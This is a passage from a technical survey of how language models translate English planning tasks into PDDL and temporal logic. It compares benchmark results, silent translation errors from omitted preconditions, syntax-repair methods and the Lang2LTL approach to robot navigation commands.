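In 2026, *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* reported much higher figures on the same ten domains, without any access to the true environment. Its framework works in three stages:

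1. A language parser extracts relations from the English, such as "robot, at, room", and the system adds word meanings from two reference databases, WordNet and VerbNet.
2. A language model writes one action at a time. A program checks the syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as two predicates `tile-clear` and `tile-free` that mean the same thing.
3. Two planners try one task with the complete domain file. If neither finds a plan, two copies of the model each analyse one planner's output and debate the cause, and a third turns the result into instructions for the next version.

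The researchers also reproduced the full search of Mahdavi and colleagues with the newer models. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | DeepSeek v4 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Domain file written in one pass | 53 | 71 |
| One pass with step-by-step reasoning | 86 | 84 |
| Full search with exploration walks | 88 | 79 |
| 2026 framework | 95 | 93 |

Better models account for much of the improvement since 2024. With step-by-step reasoning and no feedback, both newer models beat the 66% that GPT-4 reached with exploration walks, and both solved every Childsnack task. The framework's clearest advantage is in Barman, where it solved 47% of the tasks with one model and 33% with the other, while every other method solved none. The framework also used fewer than half as many tokens as exploration walks.

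But "solved" here means only that a planner finds a plan under the generated domain file. Nobody runs the plan in the true environment. By the derivation above, missing preconditions and missing "becomes false" effects can only help a file pass this test. The refinement encourages such errors because it stops as soon as either planner finds a plan. If a planner fails, an error that lets it find a plan can look like a repair.

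The researchers partly guarded against this by comparing the generated actions with the correct ones. On average, the framework had recovered 98% or 99% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects, so silent omissions are probably rare in most of these domains. But they do occur. In Grippers, GPT-5-mini's files lacked one of the domain's eight effects, and the planner still found a plan for every task. In Barman, its files lacked about eight of the 109 terms, so some of the plans counted as solved may fail in the same way as when `(used ?c)` is missing.

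*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tested two other kinds of feedback, one from checking plans and one from landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a task must meet at some point. Both clearly improved the generated domains, and simple landmark feedback could be as effective as detailed feedback on plans. A person can supply a landmark such as "the robot must hold the ball at some point" without knowing PDDL.

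### What exploration requires

Exploration walks need no expert, but they do need a good deal of prior knowledge. The system must know the environment's name for every object, as well as the name and parameters of every action. If the user calls a robot Jarvis but its name in the environment is `robot1`, no feedback can correct the mismatch. In the experiments, the system also had unusually complete descriptions. GPT-4 translated the correct domain files into English and the researchers checked the results, so the descriptions included the preconditions and effects of each action, which everyday instructions rarely spell out.

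The most demanding requirement is an environment in which failed attempts take little time and effort. To find the legal actions at one step, the system tests every possible action, which means thousands of tests with just a hundred blocks. This is fast in a simulator, where scoring one domain file on one task took less than two minutes on a 64-core server. A physical robot would have to attempt each action, undo it if it succeeded, and return everything to its starting place before the next walk.

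Some attempted actions can't be undone. A walk drawn from a permissive file may include an action in which a kitchen robot puts a second plate where one already stands, and the only way to learn that the file is wrong is to try the action. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to physical robots if recognition and control were accurate enough, but they tested it only in simulated planning domains.

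## Everyday descriptions that leave facts unsaid

Everyday instructions rarely list what every action requires and changes, unlike the descriptions in the exploration-walk experiments. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) tested how much language models depend on such details by describing the same planning tasks in three wordings, from near-PDDL to ordinary English.

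### One action in three wordings

Picking up a block from the table takes seven terms in PDDL (three preconditions and four effects). The heavily templated wording gives all seven, in phrases such as "clear block" and "arm-empty" that match the PDDL file almost word for word. The moderately templated wording reads like the rules of a game, in which the player may pick up a block only if it is clear and on the table and the player's hand is empty. Under these rules, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it and nobody has picked it up. The natural wording gives only the general rules that the arm moves one block at a time and can take only the top block of a stack.

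| Fact about picking up a block | Heavily templated | Moderately templated | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| the block must be clear | yes | yes, with a definition | implied by "top block" |
| the block must be on the table | yes | yes | no |
| the arm must be empty | yes | yes | implied by the one-block limit |
| the arm then holds the block | yes | yes | implied by "pick up" |
| the block is no longer clear | yes | implied by the definition | no |
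| the block is no longer on the table | yes | no | no |
| the arm is no longer empty | yes | implied by the one-block limit | implied by the one-block limit |

Both of the less formal wordings are vaguest about which facts an action makes false. Everyday language therefore tends to omit these effects, and omitting them causes silent failures.

Descriptions of individual tasks have gaps too. In one of Huang and Zhang's examples, a blue block is on a red one and a yellow block is on a green one. The goal is a single tower with red at the bottom, then green, yellow and blue. The initial state needs seven facts, and the natural wording supplies four of them:

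```
; in the natural description
(on-table red) (on blue red) (on-table green) (on yellow green)

; left for the translator to work out
(clear blue) (clear yellow) (arm-empty)
```

If the translator leaves out any one of the last three facts, the planner finds no plan, as with the missing `(clear C)` in the three-block task.

### How much the wording matters

Huang and Zhang asked each model to write both the domain file and the problem file, and supplied only the names and parameters of the actions. They used 100 problems in each of four domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Barman, and a version of Blocksworld with nonsense names. A planner used the model's files to search for a plan, and VAL checked the plan against reference files that the model never saw. The same models also tried to write plans directly from the English descriptions.

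GPT-4o drafted the natural descriptions, and the researchers checked that they were accurate and unambiguous. This lets the test isolate the effect of omitted facts fairly well, though real users might omit more facts or different ones.

The table gives results for Blocksworld, out of 100. Each cell shows, in order, the number of solvable files, the number that led to a correct plan, and the number of correct plans when the model planned directly.

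| Model | Heavily templated | Moderately templated | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 / 59 / 1 | 9 / 5 / 7 | 19 / 3 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 89 / 29 | 77 / 67 / 35 | 64 / 60 / 33 |
| o3-mini | 94 / 94 / 96 | 82 / 70 / 87 | 79 / 68 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 / 84 / 86 | 76 / 75 / 85 | 83 / 81 / 91 |

GPT-4o's correct translations fell from 89 to 60 as the wording became more natural, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 59 to 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was barely affected. GPT-4o's direct plans were also no worse with the natural wording, probably because a model that plans directly never has to write down that a block is clear. Huang and Zhang's discussion attributes GPT-4o's 64 solvable and 60 correct files to templated text, but their complete results list those figures under the natural wording.

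With the natural wording, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the number of correct plans from 60 to 48. Showing it a partly blanked-out template of the files instead caused the same drop.

The drop was much steeper in Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. With the moderately templated wording, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 73 solvable files, and all of them led to correct plans. With the natural wording, it wrote 51 solvable files, of which 9 led to correct plans and 42 were silent failures. The models may have supplied the missing facts in Blocksworld from memory, since it is the standard teaching example.

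In the nonsense version of Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes `attack`, and a clear block is one that has `province`. GPT-4o wrote 74 solvable files, of which 70 led to correct plans, but none of its direct plans worked. Translation evidently relies less on familiar names than direct planning does. But Huang and Zhang used only the heavily templated wording here, which states every fact, so the result does not show that a model can fill gaps in an unfamiliar domain. Nobody could guess from common sense that an object has `province` when no other object `craves` it.

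### What the errors do to the plan

Huang and Zhang examined 20 random failures by hand for each model they analysed in each domain. In natural Blocksworld, 18 of GPT-4o's 20 failures had errors in the problem file and 2 had errors in the domain file. In natural Logistics, all 20 of its failures had errors in the domain file and 19 also had errors in the problem file. Small open models often failed earlier, with syntax errors.

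A common error in the GPT models' problem files was a wrong set of facts in the initial state or the goal. The researchers observed that models often leave out `clear` facts, which rules out plans. This fits GPT-4o's results for natural Blocksworld, where 36 of its 40 failures produced no plan and 4 produced a wrong one.

In the domain file, the GPT models often wrote an `unstack` action that does not mark the block below as clear. When the arm lifts blue off red, red still counts as covered, so the arm cannot pick red up or put anything on it. The four-block task then has no solution. A task that only requires moving the top blocks to the table still works, so a user could run several easy tasks before noticing the error.

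Among the open models, the most common semantic error was swapping the parameters in the preconditions of `stack`. The action `(stack a b)` should require that the arm holds a and that b is clear, but the faulty version requires that the arm holds b and that a is clear.

```
; correct rules          ; faulty rules
(pick-up a)              (pick-up b)
(stack a b)              (stack a b)
```

In the planner's solution, the arm picks up the wrong block and then "stacks" a block it isn't holding. The faulty rules also rule out the correct plan, because block a is no longer clear once the arm has picked it up. Both plans have two steps, so the failure goes unnoticed. With errors like this, far more files can be solvable than correct. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, wrote 61 solvable files from heavily templated Blocksworld descriptions, but only 10 led to correct plans.

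Logistics leaves more room for silent errors because more of its rules are unstated. In 17 of GPT-4o's 20 failures there, the domain file had a wrong precondition, and in 19 it lacked a predicate. If the action for driving a truck doesn't require both places to be in the same city, for example, the planner can send a truck where only an aeroplane can go.

Newer models still miss unstated constraints. In one of Laule and colleagues' domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description doesn't mention that the arm can't remove a ring from underneath another one. DeepSeek v4 Flash often wrote files that allowed this, and without a review of its plans it solved only 40% of the tasks. The rate rose to 93% when the same model, in a second prompt, checked each plan against the English description and pointed out impossible moves. So the model could supply the missing constraint,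 but it did so more reliably when checking a concrete plan than when writing a set of rules.

### When the text has more than one meaning

Readers can use common sense to fill in an omitted fact correctly. For example, everyone who reads that the blue block is on top of a stack agrees that nothing is on it. An ambiguous description fits several tasks, and common sense can't settle which one the user meant. If a librarian asks a robot to put new books on the shelves, one reader may think any free space will do, while another may sort the books by category. Both readings give consistent PDDL files and valid plans.

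Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, use this example to argue against relying on a single expert, who would formalize one reading and might choose the wrong one. Their system keeps several candidates instead:

1. Several copies of a language model, set to produce varied output, each write a version of every action. The researchers supply the predicates.
2. A sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares each version with the English description of that action. The system discards versions whose similarity falls below a threshold.
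3. The system combines the remaining versions into complete sets of actions, and a planner tries each set.
4. The system ranks the resulting plans by the total similarity of their actions to the text, and the user can choose among them.

Mixing versions makes it far more likely that a correct set exists. Suppose a domain has four actions and each version of an action is correct with probability 0.5. One copy of the model gets all four right about 6% of the time. With ten versions of each action, the chance that every action has at least one correct version is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁴, or about 99.6%. But on average only about 6% of the 10,000 possible sets are correct, so the difficulty shifts to choosing a correct one.

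With ten copies of the model, the filter reduced 31,483 sets to 1,051, and the share that a planner could solve rose from 10.9% to 23.0%. So the filter kept about 240 solvable sets and discarded more than 3,000 other solvable ones. Some of the discarded sets may have been legitimate readings.

The method that set the threshold aims to keep a correct version of an action with a chosen probability, here 80%. If the four decisions were independent, it would keep a fully correct set only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The method also doesn't guarantee that the versions it keeps are correct.

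The filter can detect an action that conflicts with its description. The researchers trained the encoder to distinguish correct actions from slightly altered ones, in which they had moved, negated, removed or added a predicate. However, the filter can't reliably detect a fact that is missing from both the action and the text. If the description doesn't mention that a book must have nothing on top of it, an action without that precondition may match the text just as well as the correct action. The filter also can't use similarity to the text to determine which of two readings the user meant. Because the encoder scores each action separately, it can't check whether the actions work together.

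The researchers also collected descriptions from five business students who did not know PDDL. Their descriptions produced 8,039 solvable sets before filtering, compared with 3,419 from detailed descriptions. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn take the higher count as evidence that vague text has more interpretations. Some sets reflected real alternatives, such as allowing only books of the same category to be stacked together. But vague text could also lead a model to leave out preconditions, which makes a set easier to solve, so the count probably includes errors as well as different readings.

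Four planning experts then ranked plans without knowing where they came from. The average rank was 1.8 for plans from the reference files, 3.0 for the system's plans and 3.6 for plans that a language model wrote directly. But in a dungeon game, the experts preferred the language model's direct plans even to the reference plans, because the direct plans included picking up a sword. The planner left the sword out because the goal didn't require it. An experienced player would take it anyway, but nobody had put that preference into the description.

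### Should a strong model plan directly?

If writing down unstated facts causes so many errors, a strong model might do better to plan directly, without translating. Huang and Zhang's results partly support this. With natural Blocksworld descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini produced more correct plans directly than by translating. In Barman, translation almost never worked, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 22 of the 100 tasks by planning directly. But in Logistics with heavily templated text, DeepSeek-R1 produced 64 correct plans by translating and 22 by planning directly.

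The two methods fail in different ways, so the number of correct plans is only part of the comparison. These figures are out of 100 tasks with natural descriptions and follow from Huang and Zhang's results. "No plan" includes files with syntax errors.

| Model and domain | Translating: correct plan | Translating: no plan | Translating: wrong plan | Direct: correct plan | Direct: no correct plan |
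|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Blocksworld | 60 | 36 | 4 | 33 | 67 |
| o3-mini, Blocksworld | 68 | 21 | 11 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 81 | 17 | 2 | 91 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Logistics | 9 | 49 | 42 | 12 | 88 |

In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 failed less often when it planned directly (9 failures) than when it translated (19 failures). However, a user would have had no warning about most of the direct-planning failures, while 17 of the 19 translation failures were visible. A user could therefore have the model translate first and ask it for a direct plan only if the planner finds no plan, though Huang and Zhang did not test this. In Logistics, neither method was reliable.

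Direct planning has improved greatly since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models could not use tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. The table includes results from the paper's 2026 revision.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
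|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, so it is no longer true that language models can't plan. But the models received PDDL files, in which someone had already stated every fact and effect. That is hard to do from an everyday English description. The researchers also needed those files to reject invalid plans with VAL. A person who asks a model for a plan in English can't check it this way unless someone translates the request into PDDL.

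Tests that start from English have produced mixed results:

- Owen Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, which had translated their fully listed Blocksworld tasks perfectly, solved at most 20% of the 30-block tasks by planning directly.
- Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, had models write both files for Blocksworld and for a game about finding a coin in a house. Direct planning did better overall. Translation held up better with 50 blocks or nonsense names, but adding one sentence with an extra restriction removed that advantage and often halved the scores of both methods.
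- Laule and colleagues left preconditions and effects out of their descriptions. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the tasks by planning directly with step-by-step reasoning. It solved 45.3% with the translation method NL2Plan, and 89.6% with their own system, which can repeatedly test and revise its files.

Studies disagree about how well direct planning works on larger problems. Huang, Mohan and colleagues reported that performance dropped sharply at 50 blocks for the other models but not for Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash failed at 30. The prompts and tasks differed, so neither result shows a fixed limit. In Laule and colleagues' test, direct step-by-step planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects.

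Their results also show that when descriptions are incomplete, translation is worthwhile only if it includes some checking. A fixed translation procedure did worse than direct planning with the same model, and the best-performing system used about 21 times as many tokens as direct planning.

### Recognising that there is no plan

A complete planner with a correct description can prove that a task is impossible, but language models are poor at this. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in English and checked every action against hidden PDDL files. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck from the destination city. The English included every action's requirements and effects, so missing facts can't explain the failures.

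GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored highest when models wrote the whole plan in advance, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks. When the models acted one step at a time, the best score was 40%. An illegal action ended the attempt, yet the models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. They could have written a full plan before acting, so acting one step at a time cannot by itself explain the lower score.

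Across all methods, the models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly called a task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. Translation, by contrast, tends to make solvable tasks appear impossible. DeepSeek-R1's files for natural Blocksworld led to no plan for 17 tasks, all of which were solvable. A report that no plan exists is therefore reliable only if the translation is accurate.

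Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models without built-in long reasoning, so their figures don't describe the strongest models of 2026. But there is some evidence that this weakness persists in newer small models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes, but helped little with questions about whether a situation can ever be reached. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest models.

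### When translation is worth the effort

The case for translation is strongest when the same domain comes up repeatedly and an expert has corrected its domain file, because the planner's guarantee then depends on rules that someone has checked. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, the planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

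For a single small task described in a few casual sentences, a strong model may well be more accurate if it plans directly than if it translates the task into a formal language, since it doesn't have to spell out every unstated fact. Planning directly is reasonable if a person can read the plan before it is carried out and a mistake would do little harm. It is riskier for a robot that acts immediately, because a language model's wrong plans look much like its right ones.

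## Syntax errors in a language models have seldom seen

A planner can't search for a plan until a parser has accepted the files, and some models often fail at this first step. In Huang and Zhang's samples of 20 failed Blocksworld translations per model, Llama 3.1 70B made syntax errors in all 20 and the smaller Gemma 2 27B in 3. OpenAI's GPT models made far fewer syntax errors than the open-weight models.

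Open-weight models are useful when data must stay private or computing power is limited. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) therefore tried to generate usable PDDL with models that have under 50 billion parameters.

### One wrong word rejects the file

Language models learn to write code from their training data, which contains a vast amount of Python and very little PDDL. Text2World drew on only 1,801 public PDDL files. PDDL also has no standard vocabulary. The reference file for Blocksworld uses `arm-empty`, but models in the 2025 experiments wrote `hand-empty` and `HandEmpty` for the same fact.

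PDDL parsers are also stricter than Python. A Python program can run until it reaches a misspelled name, but a PDDL parser typically checks every name first and rejects the whole file if any is misspelled.

The table shows five typical errors. The first three are error types listed in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu). The last two are messages that a planning library returned to models during the experiments in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste).

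| What the model writes | What is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `:preconditions (and (clear ?b) ...)` | the keyword is `:precondition` | unexpected token |
| `(hand-empty)` | the domain file declares `arm-empty` | undeclared predicate |
| `:parameters (?b1)`, then `(on ?b1 ?b2)` | `?b2` is not a parameter | undeclared variable |
| `(visible waypoint2)` | visibility relates two waypoints | 'visible' takes 2 argument(s) |
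| `(at lander0 waypoint8)` | in the domain file, `at` applies only to rovers | object 'lander0' has type lander; expected rover |

### Improving the first draft

Kagitha and colleagues tested the 32B and 8B Qwen-3 models on Huang and Zhang's moderately templated tasks, with 100 tasks per domain. The models wrote both files, and VAL again checked the plans against the reference files. The 8B model scored near zero, and no remedy helped.

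The most direct remedy is grammar-constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program with the PDDL grammar blocks every token that could not continue a well-formed file, and the model chooses from the rest. The result always has the right keywords and balanced parentheses, though such a grammar can't ensure that the file declares the predicates it uses.

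Kagitha and colleagues used a strict grammar to constrain the output of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. All its Blocksworld files were well formed, but 98% had semantic errors. They suspect that the grammar blocked tokens the model needed to express the right meaning. When the grammar blocks the model's first choice, the model has to continue from a less likely token.

The follow-up study, *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026), got mixed results from the same technique. Accuracy in Blocksworld was 38% with the grammar and 36% without it, but accuracy in Logistics was zero with the grammar because the model made similar mistakes in every task.

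Another remedy is to explain PDDL in the prompt. The 2025 prompt describes each section of the two files, gives an abstract example with placeholder names, and reminds the model to balance parentheses and declare its variables. This prompt raised the 32B model's accuracy from 7% to 23% in Blocksworld. In Logistics, accuracy went from 57% to 54%, a difference of three tasks in a single run. The example has a syntax error, a comma between two objects, and the 2026 prompt repeats it.

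*Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025) also found that documentation reduces syntax errors more than semantic ones. Weaker models benefited only when they also wrote the files in parts or corrected them afterwards.

### Writing Python first

Since models know Python so well, they might do better to write Python and have a program convert it. The library Py2PDDL allows this. An action for putting down a block looks roughly like this, with `~` marking a fact that becomes false:

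```
@action(Block)
def put_down(self, x):
    before = [self.holding(x)]
    after = [self.on_table(x), self.clear(x),
             self.arm_empty(), ~self.holding(x)]
    return before, after
```

In a 2025 study, models did worse when they wrote Python with a library that converts programs to PDDL than when they wrote PDDL directly, and more than half of the Python programs failed to convert. Kagitha and colleagues suspect that the library's notation is too close to PDDL for a model's skill in Python to help. A program that does convert can still be wrong. In one that the paper labels a correct example, the pick-up action leaves the block on the table. After the stacking action, the top block doesn't count as clear, so the arm can't place a third block on it.

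In the 2026 study, the Python version worked better when the language model rewrote it as PDDL than when an automatic converter did. With QwQ-32B in Blocksworld, accuracy was 68% with the model's rewrite and 16% with the converter. A typical fault in the Python was looking up blocks by their position in a list, when the library stores them in a dictionary under keys. The converter fails on such a program, but a model can still work out from the code which block is meant.

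Writing a structured English description first consistently lowered accuracy. A free-form Python simulation of the task did about as badly, though it sometimes helped.

### Several drafts, or one draft revised

A model can also write several independent drafts. Kagitha and colleagues count a task as solved if any draft is correct. This scoring overstates the practical benefit because a user can discard drafts that don't parse or have no solution, but can't tell which of the others is correct without a reference.

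A model can also revise a single draft instead of producing several to choose from. The planning software returns an error message, and the model corrects its files. In one 2025 example, the model declared one block as a parameter of the `unstack` action but used two, then added the second parameter after receiving the error message. In Blocksworld and Logistics, three rounds of revision did about as well as the best of four independent drafts.

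The best method cut the 32B model's syntax errors in Blocksworld by 97% and its semantic errors by 47%. If the baseline is the plain prompt, which had 7% accuracy, a 47% cut in semantic errors would still leave about half of the tasks wrong.

Semantic errors probably fell less for two reasons. A file that doesn't parse can also contain semantic errors, which can be found only after the syntax is fixed. A parser also reports what is wrong and often where, which a failed search doesn't.

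In one example from the 2026 study, the model named its 14 blocks 1 to 14, which is a syntax error because PDDL names must start with a letter. After the error message, it renamed them b1 to b14. But its `putdown` action still didn't make `(arm-empty)` true, an error that doesn't break PDDL's syntax.

The 2025 researchers also gave the model feedback from VAL, which helped with some semantic errors, such as a `stack` action that didn't mark the top block as clear. But VAL had to check the plans against the reference files, which an ordinary user doesn't have. In Logistics, revising from syntax messages alone worked at least as well, which suggests that many of the rejected files were correct apart from their syntax.

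The 2026 study tested four open-weight models, the largest with about 117 billion parameters, and averaged three runs. It compared them in Blocksworld and Logistics, which gives eight combinations of model and domain:

- The best two-step method, such as one revision or Python followed by PDDL, beat both a single draft and direct planning in all eight.
- Two rounds of revision gave the best result in six.
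- Revision lost its advantage when the model had to find its own errors without the planner's messages.
- In a further test with two of the models, one revision beat the better of two independent drafts in three of four combinations.

The two-step methods' advantage over single drafts shrank on larger tasks. As tasks grew from 10 to 50 blocks, single drafts lost at most 20% in accuracy, while the two-step methods started higher but fell more steeply. The accuracy of direct planning dropped to zero at 50 blocks.

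### What a correction can cost

Tantakoun and colleagues tested revision with nine stronger models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 100 domain files. The prompt supplied the predicates and two worked examples. The table gives averages over the nine models, and its last column is the F1 score for preconditions, as in the Text2World results.

| How the model writes the domain file | Parseable at first (%) | Parseable after up to three corrections (%) | Preconditions after correction |
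|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32.4 | 87.0 | 57.1 |
| One action at a time | 64.9 | 93.3 | 64.1 |
| Each action in three parts | 61.1 | 92.7 | 63.6 |

Models that wrote the whole file often left out the requirements, which declare the PDDL features a file uses. In the other two methods, ordinary code filled them in, so some of the gap in the first column has little to do with splitting up the work.

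When models wrote one action at a time, corrections reduced grammar errors from 175 to 43 and errors in declaring names from 105 to 10, but errors in the type or number of arguments rose from 35 to 40. The checker reports one error at a time, so fixing one can expose another. Type errors are also harder to fix because the mistake could be in the action, the predicate or the type hierarchy.

More specific error messages helped. When the researchers switched to a more detailed checker and numbered the file's lines, 93% of DeepSeek-R1's files were parseable, compared with 89% in the original Text2World test. Laule and colleagues use a similar format that puts each faulty line next to its error message.

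A model can make a file parse by deleting whatever causes the error. The correction prompt in Tantakoun and colleagues' study left out the English description, so the model could not check its changes against it. When GPT-4.1 had to correct each action immediately after writing it, 84% of its files parsed before the final round of corrections, up from 63%. But its final score for preconditions fell from 64.5 to 59.6, because the corrected actions were often incomplete or oversimplified.

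### Checking whether the parts fit together

In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the domain and the problem in JSON, a common data format, instead of PDDL. Ordinary code then converted the JSON to PDDL. This prevents misplaced question marks and parentheses, but names and types can still be wrong. Of the errors their program found, 37% were arguments of the wrong type and 26% were parameters that the action didn't declare.

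The program also checks for faults that a parser accepts, such as a goal that no action can make true. A planner then tries to solve the task, and another check identifies preconditions that are false at the start and no action makes true. That check would catch the mismatch between `opened` and `door-open` in the earlier door example.

In five runs on Gripper, GPT-4's first drafts averaged 11 errors, and two or three rounds of correction removed them all. Tyreworld drafts averaged 119 errors. One of the five Tyreworld runs still had errors after 15 rounds, and in four of the five, the planner could not reach the goal. Smirnov and colleagues did not test whether the plans were right.

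Some of the advice in the error messages is also risky. If no action can achieve a goal fact, the advice is to change the actions or, if the fact isn't necessary, remove it. Removing it may make the task solvable but leave out something the user asked for.

### Calling a library instead of writing a file

Saraiva and Kirste's 2026 workshop paper proposes that models call functions such as `declare_object` and `declare_goal` instead of writing PDDL. The functions are in Unified Planning, a Python library that stores the planning task. The library checks each call against an expert's domain file, then returns either the updated task or an error message. Before planning starts, the model compares the finished task with the user's description.

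Two open-weight models were tested on 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that did not match the reference.

| Model | Writing PDDL directly | Calling the library |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.06 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.53 | 0.59 |

Fewer syntax errors probably explain only part of this improvement. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls. About 1,000 of the rejected calls tried to declare something that already existed, and only about 130 involved unknown names or arguments of the wrong type or number. The comparison also favoured the library, because the models that wrote PDDL directly got no validation messages until the planner ran.

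Building the task in small steps doesn't seem to have been essential either. The library also accepts a whole problem in one call, and 99.5% of the runs that ever used this option ended with a correct file. The simpler format and the updated task after each call may have mattered more, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

The library can't reject a well-formed but false statement. All three of GPT-OSS's wrong Blocksworld files listed blocks as clear when they were not, like the added `(clear B)` in the three-block task.

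### How much syntax still matters

The strongest current models rarely make syntax errors when they write problem files in basic PDDL. In the Planetarium tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got at most 7% of their files wrong for any reason, even without a worked example.

Domain files are harder to write without syntax errors, at least for the 2025 models that Tantakoun and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a parseable file 43% of the time in one pass and 82% of the time when it wrote one action at a time. With up to three corrections, the action-by-action rate rose to 99%. The models used advanced features, such as conditional effects, only when the prompt explicitly included them.

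Small open-weight models still need a parser's feedback, but syntax is often not their main problem. In the NL-PDDL-Bench tests, most of the untrained models' parseable files had no solution. For these models, fixing syntax alone may just replace a visible failure with a file that parses but is still wrong.

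## Instructions about order and timing

The goals in the earlier sections describe only the situation at the end of a plan. An instruction such as "Visit the pharmacy, but never before the bank" constrains the whole route, because two routes can end at the pharmacy even if only one stops at the bank first. An expert could express this in PDDL with an extra predicate such as `bank-visited`, and later versions of PDDL include timing features. But for robot navigation, researchers often translate such instructions into temporal logic, a family of formal languages whose formulas describe entire paths.

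### Formulas that accept or reject a path

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a path as a sequence of steps. At each step, a basic statement such as `bank` ("the robot is at the bank") is either true or false. Formulas combine these statements with "and" (`&`), "not" (`!`) and four operators about time.

| Operator | Name | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| `F p` | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
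| `G p` | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| `X p` | next | p is true at the next step |
| `p U q` | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The instruction about the pharmacy becomes:

`F pharmacy & (!pharmacy U bank)`

For example, a robot might have to reach the pharmacy at some point, but stay out of it until it has reached the bank. "Until" is stricter in linear temporal logic (LTL) than in English. A patient told to wait in a room until a nurse calls can follow that instruction even if no nurse ever calls, but `p U q` is false if q never happens. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people understand LTL, found that some people overlook that q must happen.

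A planner typically converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a path one step at a time and records only how far the task has progressed. This formula needs four states:

| Current state | Robot at the bank | Robot at the pharmacy | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | bank visited | rejected | start |
| bank visited | bank visited | accepted | bank visited |
| accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
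| rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The planner then searches over pairs of a place on the map and a state of the automaton. A map with 50 places and an automaton with four states give 200 pairs. The pharmacy paired with "accepted" is different from the pharmacy paired with "rejected", and the planner looks for a route to the first. For tasks that never end, such as patrolling, the automaton accepts a path that keeps returning to an accepting state.

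### Two readings of "then"

"Go to the bank, then the pharmacy" sounds clear, but it has at least two plausible translations:

```
F (bank & F pharmacy)              the pharmacy at some point after the bank
F pharmacy & (!pharmacy U bank)    no pharmacy until the bank
```

A robot's path from the pharmacy to the bank and back to the pharmacy satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Every path that satisfies the second also satisfies the first, so writing the first by mistake can allow extra paths but cannot rule out correct ones.

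Suppose the only road to the bank runs through the pharmacy. If the user meant the second formula and the translator wrote the first, the translation fails silently, and the planner sends the robot through the pharmacy to the bank and back. If the user meant the first and the translator wrote the second, the planner finds no route.

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two types of instruction from many others, including a looser type that allows any order and a stricter one that also forbids returning to the bank before visiting the pharmacy.

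| Path | Any order | Pharmacy after bank | No pharmacy until bank | Bank only once before pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank, pharmacy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bank, street, bank, pharmacy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| pharmacy, bank, pharmacy | yes | yes | no | no |
| pharmacy, bank | yes | no | no | no |

### Lang2LTL: separating the places from the logic

A translator can get the places wrong as well as their order. Lang2LTL, the system that Liu, Yang and colleagues built, handles the two problems in separate steps. Take the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank":

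1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that name places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A program matches each phrase to a landmark in a map database, using a sentence encoder to find the closest entry. Here the matches are `walmart` and `chase`.
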